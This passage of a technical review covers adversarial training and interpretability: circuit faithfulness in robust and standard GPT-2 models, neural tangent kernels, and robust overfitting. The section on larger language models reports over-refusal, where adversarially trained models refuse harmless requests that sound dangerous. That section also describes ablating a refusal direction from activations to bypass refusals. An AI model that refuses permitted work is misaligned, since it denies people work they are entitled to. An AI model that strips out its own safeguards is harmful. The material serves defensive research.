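Ismalej and colleagues also used M-PHATE to follow clean test images through all 50 epochs of training. The first hidden layer followed a fairly steady path, while the second was hard to track, especially in networks trained with larger perturbation budgets. Paths became irregular earlier in the adversarially trained networks than in the standard ones. At 16/255, the FGSM network's path looked most like the standard network's. The first layer's steady path resembles the early settling of the first layers in Cianfarani and colleagues' much larger networks,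 but this comparison rests on visual inspection of low-dimensional plots. Because the study used only one-step attacks, some of the measured robustness may also come from gradient masking.

### What similarity scores can establish

A CKA score is hard to interpret without knowing what score unrelated representations would get. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this baseline can be well above zero if the representations have many neurons and the test uses few images. With 500 independent, equally variable neurons in each network and 1,000 images, the expected score is about 0.33. Searching many pairs of layers for the best match raises the baseline further.

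To correct for this, they shuffle the images in one of the two tables many times and recalculate the score each time, which shows how much similarity arises by chance. They tested an earlier claim this way, that vision and language models converge as they grow. Most of the convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared, but the overlap in which images or texts are close neighbours remained. By chance, two networks would share only about 1% of an image's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 images.

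Other corrections help only partly, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no estimator can remove all the bias from CKA. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that ordinary CKA can even rise in language models when noise destroys real similarity. The number of neurons alone cannot explain why CKA rises with robustness on ImageNet, because it stays the same for a given architecture at every training budget. But the CKA score expected by chance also depends on how many directions the activations spread across, which adversarial training could change. Repeating the ImageNet comparison with shuffled images would show how much of the trend is real.

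Even a well-calibrated similarity score describes only how a particular set of images is arranged, not which features produce that arrangement. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) reports that two layers can have high CKA with different features, or low CKA with related ones. The study used sparse autoencoders to follow individual features and found that they developed in varied ways, while CKA showed only a general trend. Inverted images give a more direct view of the features a network uses, and the evidence that robust networks share more of these features is fairly consistent across datasets. But establishing what a layer contributes requires changing it and measuring the effect on the network's answers, as Klabunde and colleagues did with the final classifier.

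## Circuits in robust and standard transformers

Circuit analysis is more detailed than similarity scores, which describe a whole layer at once. Researchers change individual connections inside a network and measure the effect on one behaviour. The network they have studied most in this way is GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head copies information from earlier tokens (words or parts of words) to later ones, while an MLP transforms each token's representation separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, which all later components take as input. The model is therefore a graph, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges. A circuit is a small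 part of this graph that can produce a given behaviour on its own.

### The indirect-object task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) searched GPT-2 Small for the circuit that completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the difference averages 3.56.

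The circuit contains 26 attention heads and works in roughly three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this to steer attention at the end of the sentence away from "John". "Name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

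Two of their findings complicate any measurement of circuit size. Disabling all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Some other heads consistently lowered the score of the correct name.

### Faithfulness and edge attribution

A circuit is faithful if the behaviour survives when only the circuit works normally. To test this, Hanna and colleagues use a second, corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer, which could be the same sentence with the two names swapped. They run the model on the clean prompt but give every edge outside the circuit the activation it has on the corrupted one. If Y is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", faithfulness is

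$$F = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}) - Y(\text{corrupted})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted})}$$

Suppose Y is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the swapped one. A circuit with a Y of 3 is then 87.5% faithful, and one with no preference between the names is still 50% faithful. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference, on a scale where no preference counts as 0%. The same result would be 93.5% on the scale with swapped names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares several published tests and finds that each differs from all the others in at least one choice of method, so circuit sizes are comparable only when the test is the same.

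Testing every edge separately would require tens of thousands of runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, instead estimate all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge with activation z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one, the estimated change in the loss is

$$(z' - z)^\top \nabla L$$

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the receiving component. The k edges with the largest estimates, ignoring signs, form the circuit.

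The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two activations. On one task, it explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. If the loss is flat at the clean activation, for example, an important edge gets a score of zero. EAP-IG, a method from Hanna and colleagues, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Across six tasks, its circuits were at least as faithful as those from the simpler estimate.

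### Adversarial training on token embeddings

An attacker can change a pixel slightly, for example from 120 to 121, but can't make a similarly small change to a token such as "store". Attacks on text therefore have to search through combinations of whole tokens. One such attack can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, which is too slow to repeat throughout training.

A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, which can change by small amounts. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) therefore run a version of PGD on the embeddings. They cap the l2 length of each token's perturbation at 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real token. The attack makes a harmful answer more likely, and training then makes the model more likely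 to refuse. The procedure took about 1/299 of the computation of an earlier method that searched over real text.

The resulting models also resisted attacks made of real text. Fu and Wang (2026) partly explain this in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They proved an upper bound on a simplified linear transformer's error under input attacks, and this bound falls as the embedding budget used in training grows. Embedding-space training also lowered the success rate of a standard text attack on all six language models they tested, from 84.6% to 12.6% for Vicuna-7B. But after this training, a judge preferred Vicuna's ordinary answers to a reference model's only 37% of the time, down from 77%.

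### A matched pair of GPT-2 models

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) used embedding attacks to test whether robust training makes circuits smaller. All seven models started from the released GPT-2 Small and trained on the same one billion tokens of web text in the same order. One received ordinary training. The other six also trained on embeddings that a ten-step attack had perturbed to raise the next-token loss. These six differed in the attack budget (5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length) and in the weight on the perturbed loss (20% or 50%).

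Training had to continue from an already trained model because a model trained from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens reached only 55.4% accuracy on the indirect-object task, where guessing gives 50%.

The robust candidates had to pass two checks:

- They had to keep at least 85% accuracy on the indirect-object task. All six scored at least 99.4%, and the standard model scored 99.6%.
- Their loss under the ten-step attack had to be within 0.10 of their loss under a one-step attack, to guard against gradient masking. Four of the six passed.

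Elimadi then chose the candidate whose loss rose least under attack. This candidate had the largest budget and the larger weight. The attack raised its loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the standard model. This means the attack cut the typical probability of the correct next token to about 70% of its clean value in the robust model and about 19% in the standard model. These figures measure robustness to embedding attacks, not to changes in real text.

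To compare representations, Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on the activations entering the eighth layer of each model. With equal dictionary sizes and about 32 active entries per token, the average squared reconstruction error was 1.129 for the robust model and 1.160 for the standard one. The gap is under 3%, but it was consistent across three training runs of the autoencoders and remained after rescaling the activations to a common length.

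The number of active features differed more. On the indirect-object prompts, the robust model had 1,196 active dictionary entries at the relevant positions, 26% fewer than the standard model's 1,612. This count fell steadily across all seven models as robustness increased. Reconstruction error was lower in every adversarially trained model than in the standard one, but it did not fall consistently as robustness increased.

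It took 276 features in the robust model and 343 in the standard one to account for 90% of the total estimated effect on the answer. These are similar shares of each model's active features (23% and 21%), so the robust model's smaller count does not mean that a few features dominate its answer.

A further measurement, made without autoencoders, showed that activation variance was concentrated in somewhat fewer directions in the more robust models. This could explain part of their lower reconstruction error, as it could for the robust image classifiers that Gorton and Lewis studied.

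### Why the smaller circuit depends on the threshold

If simpler representations meant simpler circuits, the robust model should have needed fewer edges at every level of faithfulness. Elimadi ranked the edges with EAP-IG on 200 prompts and recorded the first circuit size that reached each level:

| Faithfulness required | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
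| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The underlying faithfulness scores show why the answer changes:

| Edges kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

The standard model's 512 highest-ranked edges recover more of the behaviour than the robust model's do. But going from 1,000 to 8,000 edges raises the standard model's faithfulness by only four percentage points. When the faithfulness threshold falls in this range, a small difference in faithfulness makes a large difference in circuit size. At 2,000 edges, for example, the standard model is one percentage point short of 90%.

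The eightfold difference at 95% also depends on counting the first time each model reaches 95%. The robust model reaches 97% with 2,000 edges but drops back to 92% with 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as more edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard one 16,000, a twofold difference. 16,000 edges are about half the graph, far more than a circuit usually has. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% faithfulness, and neither GPT-2 model reached 85% with 512 edges.

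Very small circuits in both models had negative faithfulness, meaning that they favoured the wrong name even more than the fully corrupted model did. Elimadi says this is probably because ranking edges by absolute score includes some that work against the correct answer, as some heads in the original circuit do.

Robust models also had smaller circuits at high thresholds in further comparisons. All six adversarially trained models needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. In a second pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text, the standard model needed 4,000 edges for 90% and 8,000 for 95%, while the robust model needed 1,000 and 2,000. The robust model in this pair also had the smaller circuit at 70%, where the standard model had the smaller one in the first pair.

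The circuit sizes tested were widely spaced, so a result of 4,000 edges means only that the circuit reached the threshold somewhere above 2,000 edges and no higher than 4,000. The standard model could therefore need from about two to nearly eight times as many edges as the robust one at the 90% threshold, and from about four to sixteen times as many at 95%. Elimadi did not repeat the standard training run or the circuit search with other prompts, so we don't know how much these results vary by chance.

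The circuits EAP-IG found are also not necessarily the smallest that exist. EAP-IG relies on gradients, and adversarial training tends to make a network's loss closer to linear, at least in image classifiers, so the method may simply rank the robust model's edges more accurately than the standard model's. Measuring each edge's true effect in both models would test this, and is feasible for a model as small as GPT-2 Small. Backup components could also matter, but Elimadi's test for them used sets of only 10 to 14 components, with faithfulness far below 85%.

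The result covers one small model and one task on which the robust and standard versions perform equally well. On a second task, the models had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones was 0.67 for the standard model and 0.44 for the robust one. The robust model again had the smaller circuit at 95%, with 2,000 edges compared with the standard model's 8,000, but it may need fewer edges because it does the task less well.

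### Refusal in larger language models

Researchers have not yet compared circuits in larger models under equally controlled conditions, but some have measured how adversarial training changes the way these models represent harmful requests. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Llama 2 7B, a chat model with seven billion weights. They are the released model, one trained further with perturbed embeddings, and one given latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations of a hidden layer (here the fourth).

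After latent training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in activation differences within 100 pairs of instructions, each with one harmful and one harmless instruction. The figure was 54% for the released model and 49% after embedding training. Latent training had therefore concentrated the distinction between harmful and harmless instructions, while embedding training had changed it little.

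Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's main refusal direction from its activations and gave it 520 harmful requests. The embedding-trained model still refused 38% of them, the released model 20% and the latent-trained model 17%. The difference between the last two is too small to be reliable. Removing the direction taken from the latent-trained model reduced refusals the most in all three models, which fits the idea that latent training makes refusal easier to isolate. The attacker edits the model's activations directly, so the test does not measure resistance to adversarial prompts.

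*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports a side effect of adversarial training in models with seven to eight billion weights. Before adversarial training, harmless requests that merely sound dangerous had representations close to those of other harmless requests. Afterwards, they lay between the harmless and harmful groups, which would explain why such models refuse too many harmless requests. Three existing forms of latent adversarial training raised the share of these requests that Llama 3 8B refused from 10% to between 29% and 45%. Adjusting the activations for such requests at run time, without retraining, lowered the refusal rate by 15 to 38 percentage points in three models, which suggests that the shift causes at least part of the problem.

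To locate the neurons that attacks depend on, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ranked the MLP neurons of language-model classifiers by their activations and gradients. Most of the important neurons were in early and middle layers. Perturbations computed without the lowest-ranked quarter of neurons still worked on the full model.

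### Vision transformers fine-tuned on blur and noise

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on 10,000 images with either blur or random noise. They use "adversarial" loosely, since these corruptions are not worst-case attacks chosen for a particular network. The study therefore concerns robustness to ordinary image damage, and a network that handles blur well may still fail under PGD.

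Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but barely changed accuracy on noisy or clean images. Training on noise did not help with blur.

To see where the improvement arose, Gao and colleagues applied the final classifier to the representation at each layer. After fine-tuning, the correct class became the top prediction at an earlier layer on corrupted images, especially blurred ones. Blur also changed how widely attention was spread over the image, most of all in the original network. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this change, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made attention more or less focused.

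The similarity between the sparse autoencoder features of a clean image and those of its blurred copy, measured at the second-to-last layer, had nearly the same distribution before and after fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues infer that the learned representations did not change fundamentally. That goes somewhat beyond the measurement, because two networks can respond to blur by the same amount while using different features. By contrast, adversarially trained image classifiers represent clean and attacked images much more similarly than standard classifiers do. The difference could come from the kind of perturbation or from the transformer's much shorter fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same transformer on PGD perturbations for the same length of time would help separate the two.

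## How features and robustness change over training

It is hard to tell from a finished network when its features formed or whether it was once more robust, so researchers have measured networks repeatedly during training. Under adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images usually rises to a peak and then declines.

### The neural tangent kernel

A training step on one image also changes the network's output for other images. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly two images are linked in this way. For a network with weights w and a single output f, it is

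$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x)^\top \nabla_w f(x')$$

An image's gradient lists how fast the network's output for that image changes as each weight increases. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients for three images are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −2). The kernel is 3 between the first and second images and 0 between the first and third. A gradient step on the first image that raises its output by 0.5 changes the weights by (0.2, 0.1). This raises the second image's output by 0.3 and leaves the third's unchanged.

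For n images, the kernel is an n × n table. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the images, and its eigenvalues determine how fast training fits each pattern. If the kernel stays fixed and the loss is squared error, the part of pattern i that remains unfitted after t steps shrinks in proportion to

$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and λᵢ is the eigenvalue. If ηλ is 0.1 for one pattern and 0.001 for another, 20 steps fit 86% of the first and 2% of the second.

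In an extremely wide network trained with tiny steps, the kernel stays fixed. Researchers call this lazy training. In networks of practical size, the kernel changes during training, and these changes show how the network's features develop.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, first studied the fixed kernels of infinitely wide networks. They treated each eigenvector's contribution to the prediction as a separate feature and measured how well each feature distinguished cars from planes in CIFAR-10, with and without an FGSM attack. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. One seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label on clean images but failed under attack. Training fits the features with the largest eigenvalues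 first, so an infinitely wide network learns its robust features early and adds fragile ones later.

Discarding the fragile features did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust. Other results also suggest that a robust network needs a different kernel. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) proved that networks in the lazy regime remain vulnerable to a single-step gradient attack, even when they do well on new clean data.

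### How adversarial training changes the kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe next trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with and without PGD attacks at a budget of 8/255, and tracked its kernel during training. The kernel's norm (its overall size) grew orders of magnitude larger under standard training than under adversarial training. They consider this unsurprising, since a robust network should treat two images as similar less readily.

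They also measured how much of the kernel lay in its 20 largest eigenvalues:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{20} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i^2}$$

This share was larger under adversarial training. Tsilivis and Kempe infer that the network came to depend more on its most robust features. The inference relies on the top features still being the robust ones after the kernel has changed, which they had shown only for fixed kernels. The adversarial kernel also rotated further from its starting point than the standard one, but settled within a few epochs.

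In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether the kernel alone can make a classifier robust. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at a budget of 4/255. The kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs. They then froze it, discarded the network's output, and trained a new linear classifier that used each image's gradient as its features. Although this classifier was trained only on clean images, it had 55.5% robust accuracy, compared with 51.8% for the original network. A classifier built on the kernel of a standard network reached 41.4%, although the standard network itself had almost no robust accuracy.

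The exact figures need caution because Loo and colleagues used a PGD attack that they acknowledge is unproven against classifiers of this kind. When they trained adversarially on a frozen standard kernel, they measured 76.2% robust accuracy, so far above their other results that gradient masking may well have inflated it. Their baseline is also weak, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 56.9% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at the same budget. Running AutoAttack on the frozen-kernel classifiers would show how much of the gain is real. The result for the kernel of an untrained network is more secure. Adversarial training on it failed almost completely, with 10.5% clean accuracy, so the kernel has to learn from data before it can support a robust classifier.

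The early settling was temporary. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, tracked ResNet-18 networks over 200 epochs of training, dividing the learning rate by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. The kernel changed quickly for about 10 epochs, barely changed until epoch 100, and then changed sharply again after the first cut in the learning rate.

Li and colleagues used the quiet period to save computation, training on clean images for the first 100 epochs and adversarially for the last 100. The network was about as robust as one trained adversarially throughout, and training took 64% as long. Switching at epoch 140 cut this to 49%. Robustness therefore does not depend on training on attacks while the kernel first forms. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's account, in which adversarial training corrects features that clean training has already learned.

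The studies disagree about how much the early kernels differ. Li and colleagues report that all their training methods produced the same kernel in the first stage, and that the kernels diverged only after the learning rate fell. Loo and colleagues found distinct standard and adversarial kernels well before epoch 100. But when they switched a network from clean to adversarial training at epoch 50, its kernel changed little compared with the rapid change at the start of training, so the disagreement may be mostly about what counts as a large difference. Loo and colleagues also found that adversarial kernels had more evenly spread eigenvalues than standard ones. In Li and colleagues' longer runs, this difference disappeared after the learning rate fell, so it is not a reliable sign of robustness.

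### Robust overfitting

The first cut in the learning rate is also where test robustness usually peaks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, adversarially trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Soon after the cut at epoch 100, robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8%. By the end it had fallen to 48.6%, although robust accuracy on the training images had kept rising. They call this robust overfitting. It also occurred on other datasets:

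| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Best robust test accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, while robust accuracy declined, so someone watching only clean accuracy would have missed the decline. The ImageNet result is less clear because Rice and colleagues continued training a released model, its accuracy varied widely between epochs, and its clean accuracy fell too.

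Robust overfitting differs from the sudden collapse that can occur in one-step training because the network stays robust to the same attack on its training images but fails to generalize that robustness to new images. Standard training rarely has this problem, and practitioners often train for as long as they can.

Rice and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule for a ResNet-18 to test whether cutting the rate causes the decline in robust accuracy. Moving the cut among epochs 60, 70, 80 and 90 changed the best robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.006 gave a peak of 54.0%, while cutting it only to 0.05 gave 50.7%. Robust overfitting followed in each case. Lowering the rate gradually produced smoother curves with lower peaks, but robust accuracy still declined. On SVHN, where training began at a rate of 0.01, the decline started before any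 cut.

A low learning rate thus seems to matter more than the cut itself. This may be because smaller steps let the network fit finer detail. At first, some of this detail also helps on new images, but later most of it is specific to the training set.

Larger networks also lose robust accuracy as training continues. Doubling the width of the Wide ResNet raised the best robust accuracy to 58.2% and the final robust accuracy to 51.2%, which is still seven points lower. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) gives theoretical support for this in one simplified setting. It proves that very wide networks in the kernel regime achieve the best possible rate of robust error if training stops early, but that their robust error can grow without limit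 if they train until they fit the data exactly.

### Memorized hard examples

One explanation of robust overfitting is that the network eventually memorizes training images it cannot classify by general rules. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks have the capacity for this by giving the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. Ordinary PGD training failed to converge. TRADES, a variant that combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack, reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, even under attack. A network can therefore memorize perturbed images with random labels.

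Dong and colleagues blame the usual one-hot labels, which assign a probability of 100% to one class and 0% to the rest. Some images naturally lie close to a decision boundary, and a perturbed version may look partly like another class. The one-hot label is then slightly wrong, and the network can fit it only by memorizing the image.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the images responsible. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training, and compared the 10,000 hardest with the 10,000 easiest. Robust accuracy on the hard images began to rise when the learning rate fell at epoch 100, just as robust accuracy on test images began to fall rapidly. Accuracy on the easy images did not change.

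They also used a linear classifier to show why attacks make hard images more influential. An image's influence on the weights is roughly proportional to 1 − σ(d), where d is its distance from the decision boundary and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts a score to a probability. For a hard image at a distance of 1, this factor is 0.27. An attack that moves the image 0.5 closer raises it to 0.38. For an easy image at a distance of 5, the same attack raises it only from 0.007 to 0.011.

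The learning rate fell at the same moment, and this drop could have caused both changes separately. Lee and colleagues therefore trained networks for 100 epochs and then removed the hard images from the training set. This raised robust test accuracy in adversarial training more than it raised clean test accuracy in standard training. The result is good evidence that hard examples contribute to the decline, especially since the networks had less data to learn from, but it does not show that they account for all of it.

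### Cross-class features

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that the network also stops using features that several classes share, which they call cross-class features. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish both cars and trucks from animals. Class-specific features, by contrast, belong to a single class.

To measure their use, they split the score of class i into the contributions of the individual activations g(x) in the second-to-last layer. These contributions form an attribution vector:

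$$A_i(x) = \big(g(x)_1 W_{i,1},\; \dots,\; g(x)_n W_{i,n}\big)$$

They average this vector over the attacked test images of class i and calculate the cosine between the averages for every pair of classes. Class attribution similarity (CAS) is the sum of the positive cosines:

$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max\left(\frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|},\; 0\right)$$

Suppose wheels contribute 3 to the scores of both cars and trucks, a rounded roof contributes 4 to cars only, and a cargo box contributes 4 to trucks only. The vectors are (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4), with a cosine of 0.36. If the contribution of wheels falls to 1, the cosine falls to 0.06.

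Wei and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with three budgets. With a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108.

| Training budget | CAS at epoch 10, best epoch and end | Robust accuracy at epoch 10, best epoch and end |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7, 25.6, 9.0 | 36.9%, 47.8%, 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6, 18.9, 8.7 | 29.8%, 38.7%, 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4, 17.5, 8.4 | 23.8%, 31.3%, 28.1% |

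With the smallest budget, the average positive cosine over the 90 ordered pairs of the ten classes rose from 0.19 to 0.28 and then fell to 0.10. CAS also fell after the most robust epoch on two other datasets, under l2 attacks and in a vision transformer. With a budget of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, CAS hardly changed. Heat maps of the image regions behind each decision were consistent with this. For one attacked photograph of a car, the network at its best epoch responded to the whole vehicle, including a wheel. At the end of training, it responded mainly to the roof and misclassified the image.

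However, CAS alone does not measure robustness. The network was more robust at the end of training than at epoch 10, although its CAS was much lower. Wei and colleagues also note that robust accuracy declines less with very large budgets, which they attribute to the network having fewer cross-class features to lose. But relative to the peak, the decline is about the same for all three budgets, between 10% and 12%, so there may be little difference to explain.

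They suggest that cross-class features help reduce the training loss at first, when it is high, but later make it harder to reduce further. For example, a wheel raises the scores for both "car" and "truck", but the one-hot label for an image of a car penalizes any probability given to "truck". The network can lower its training loss further by relying on features unique to cars, even if this makes it worse on new images.

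### A model with shared features

To support this account, Wei and colleagues analysed a model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ in the classes that have it, and is zero in the others. A linear classifier gives weight w₁ to class-specific features and w₂ to shared ones. Its training loss depends on the difference, under attack, between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The loss also includes a penalty λ on large weights.

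Solving for the best weights gives

$$w_1 = \frac{\mu - 2\varepsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi} - 2\varepsilon}{\lambda}\right)$$

The term 2ε appears because the attacker can both lower a feature that favours the correct class and raise one that favours the rival. Each shared feature helps against only one of the two rivals, so the stronger rival is the one opposed by the smaller shared feature. On average, that smaller feature lies σ/√π below μ. With μ and σ both equal to 1, the classifier uses shared features only if ε is below about 0.22, but it uses class-specific features up to ε = 0.5. This matches the theorem that training drops shared features first as ε grows.

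The model supports the rest of the account less well. It compares different budgets, not different times in training, so it does not show that a network first learns shared features and then drops them. Wei and colleagues also prove that a larger w₂, up to the value of w₁, makes the correct class more likely to beat any single other class under attack, but the result does not cover beating all the other classes at once. If ε is 0.3 in the example above, raising w₂ from zero to w₁ increases the probability of beating a given other class from 66% to 71%, but lowers the probability of beating both from 66% to 57%. Above the threshold, a classifier in this model can therefore be more robust without the shared features.

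### Why soft labels help

A soft label spreads some probability over several classes, such as 85% for "car" and 10% for "truck". In distillation, these probabilities come from another network. Soft labels improve adversarial training and reduce robust overfitting. Wei and colleagues argue that this is because the network no longer has to suppress shared features such as wheels to match the label exactly. In a network trained with distillation, CAS was nearly the same at the best epoch and at the end of training. Label smoothing gives a little probability to every wrong class. In the three-class model, it also raises the budget at which the classifier stops using shared features.

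The memorization account predicts the same benefit for a different reason. Dong and colleagues used a network's own past predictions to soften its targets, a method called temporal ensembling. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) describes the update as

$$z(x) \leftarrow \eta\, z(x) + (1-\eta)\, p(x)$$

where p(x) is the network's current prediction, z(x) is the running average and η (here not the learning rate) sets how slowly the average changes. A penalty keeps the prediction for the perturbed image close to this average. It switches on near the first learning-rate cut and stops the network from becoming very confident about images with a high loss. Dong and colleagues report that it largely eliminates robust overfitting.

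Both accounts predict that soft labels help, so the success of soft labels doesn't show which is right. Both could be, since memorizing hard images with full confidence might push the classes' attribution vectors apart. Wei and colleagues include memorization in their own account. One useful test would be to measure CAS in a network trained without the hard images. If CAS still fell while robust accuracy held steady, the loss of cross-class features would be an unlikely cause of the decline in robust accuracy.

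A third explanation is that late training moves the weights into a sharp region of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the loss. Wei and colleagues list penalties on sharpness among the known remedies for robust overfitting. But these penalties also limit how closely a network can fit its training data, so they may work by preventing memorization. None of the three explanations yet accounts for Cianfarani and colleagues' finding that overfitting mainly affects the deeper layers, although CAS does concern the last of these layers.

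### Early layers and image corruption

Robustness to natural corruptions, such as noise, blur and changes in contrast, can also fade during standard training (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*). These experiments don't concern adversarial attacks.

Yang and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar a ResNet-18's representations of clean and corrupted images were throughout training. In the shallow layers, those nearest the input, the similarity was highest early on and then declined. In deeper layers it fluctuated without a clear trend. They also took shallow layers from early, middle and late in training, froze them, and retrained the rest of the network. The loss changed more gradually as they perturbed the input when the frozen layers came from early in training.

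They then tried two ways of keeping the early state. The first, freezing, fixes the shallow layers early in training while the deeper layers continue to learn. The second, rewinding, lets training proceed, then resets the shallow layers to their earlier weights and continues training with a very low learning rate for those layers. A standard ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of images correctly on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the ImageNet test images. Freezing raised this to 42.5% and rewinding to 43.1%. Both methods can lower accuracy on clean images. In networks trained with label smoothing, for example, it fell from 76.6% to 74.5% with freezing and 74.7% with rewinding.

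These interventions are good evidence that late changes in the shallow layers reduce resistance to corruption, but weaker evidence that useful features emerge early. On a smaller version of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues froze the shallow layers at different points from epoch 0 to epoch 40, and earlier freezing gave slightly better accuracy on corrupted images. Layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting weights, so the benefit may come mainly from preventing the shallow layers from fitting clean images too closely.

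### A timeline

The epochs in this timeline are from CIFAR-10 training runs of about 200 epochs. Where a study specifies the first learning-rate cut, it is at epoch 100. The last row covers standard training on ImageNet and its subsets.

| Period | What researchers observed | What they tested by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs 1–10 | The kernel changes rapidly | Keeping the kernel of an untrained network prevents it from learning the task well |
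| Epochs 10–100 | The kernel barely changes; the use of cross-class features grows | Clean training until epoch 100, then adversarial training, gives similar final robustness |
| Epochs 100–110 | The kernel starts changing again; robust test accuracy peaks | Moving the learning-rate cut to epochs 60–90 barely changes the peak, and the decline still follows |
| Epoch 110 to the end | Robust test accuracy falls; the network fits hard images and uses fewer cross-class features | Removing hard images raises robust accuracy; soft labels reduce the decline and preserve cross-class features |
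| Standard training, early to late | Shallow layers become less resistant to corruption | Freezing or rewinding them improves accuracy on corrupted images |

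## The sudden collapse of robustness in one-step training

One-step adversarial training, which uses FGSM perturbations, takes about a quarter as much computation as training with seven-step PGD, but it often fails abruptly. The network grows more robust for several epochs, then loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks within a single epoch, though it still withstands FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

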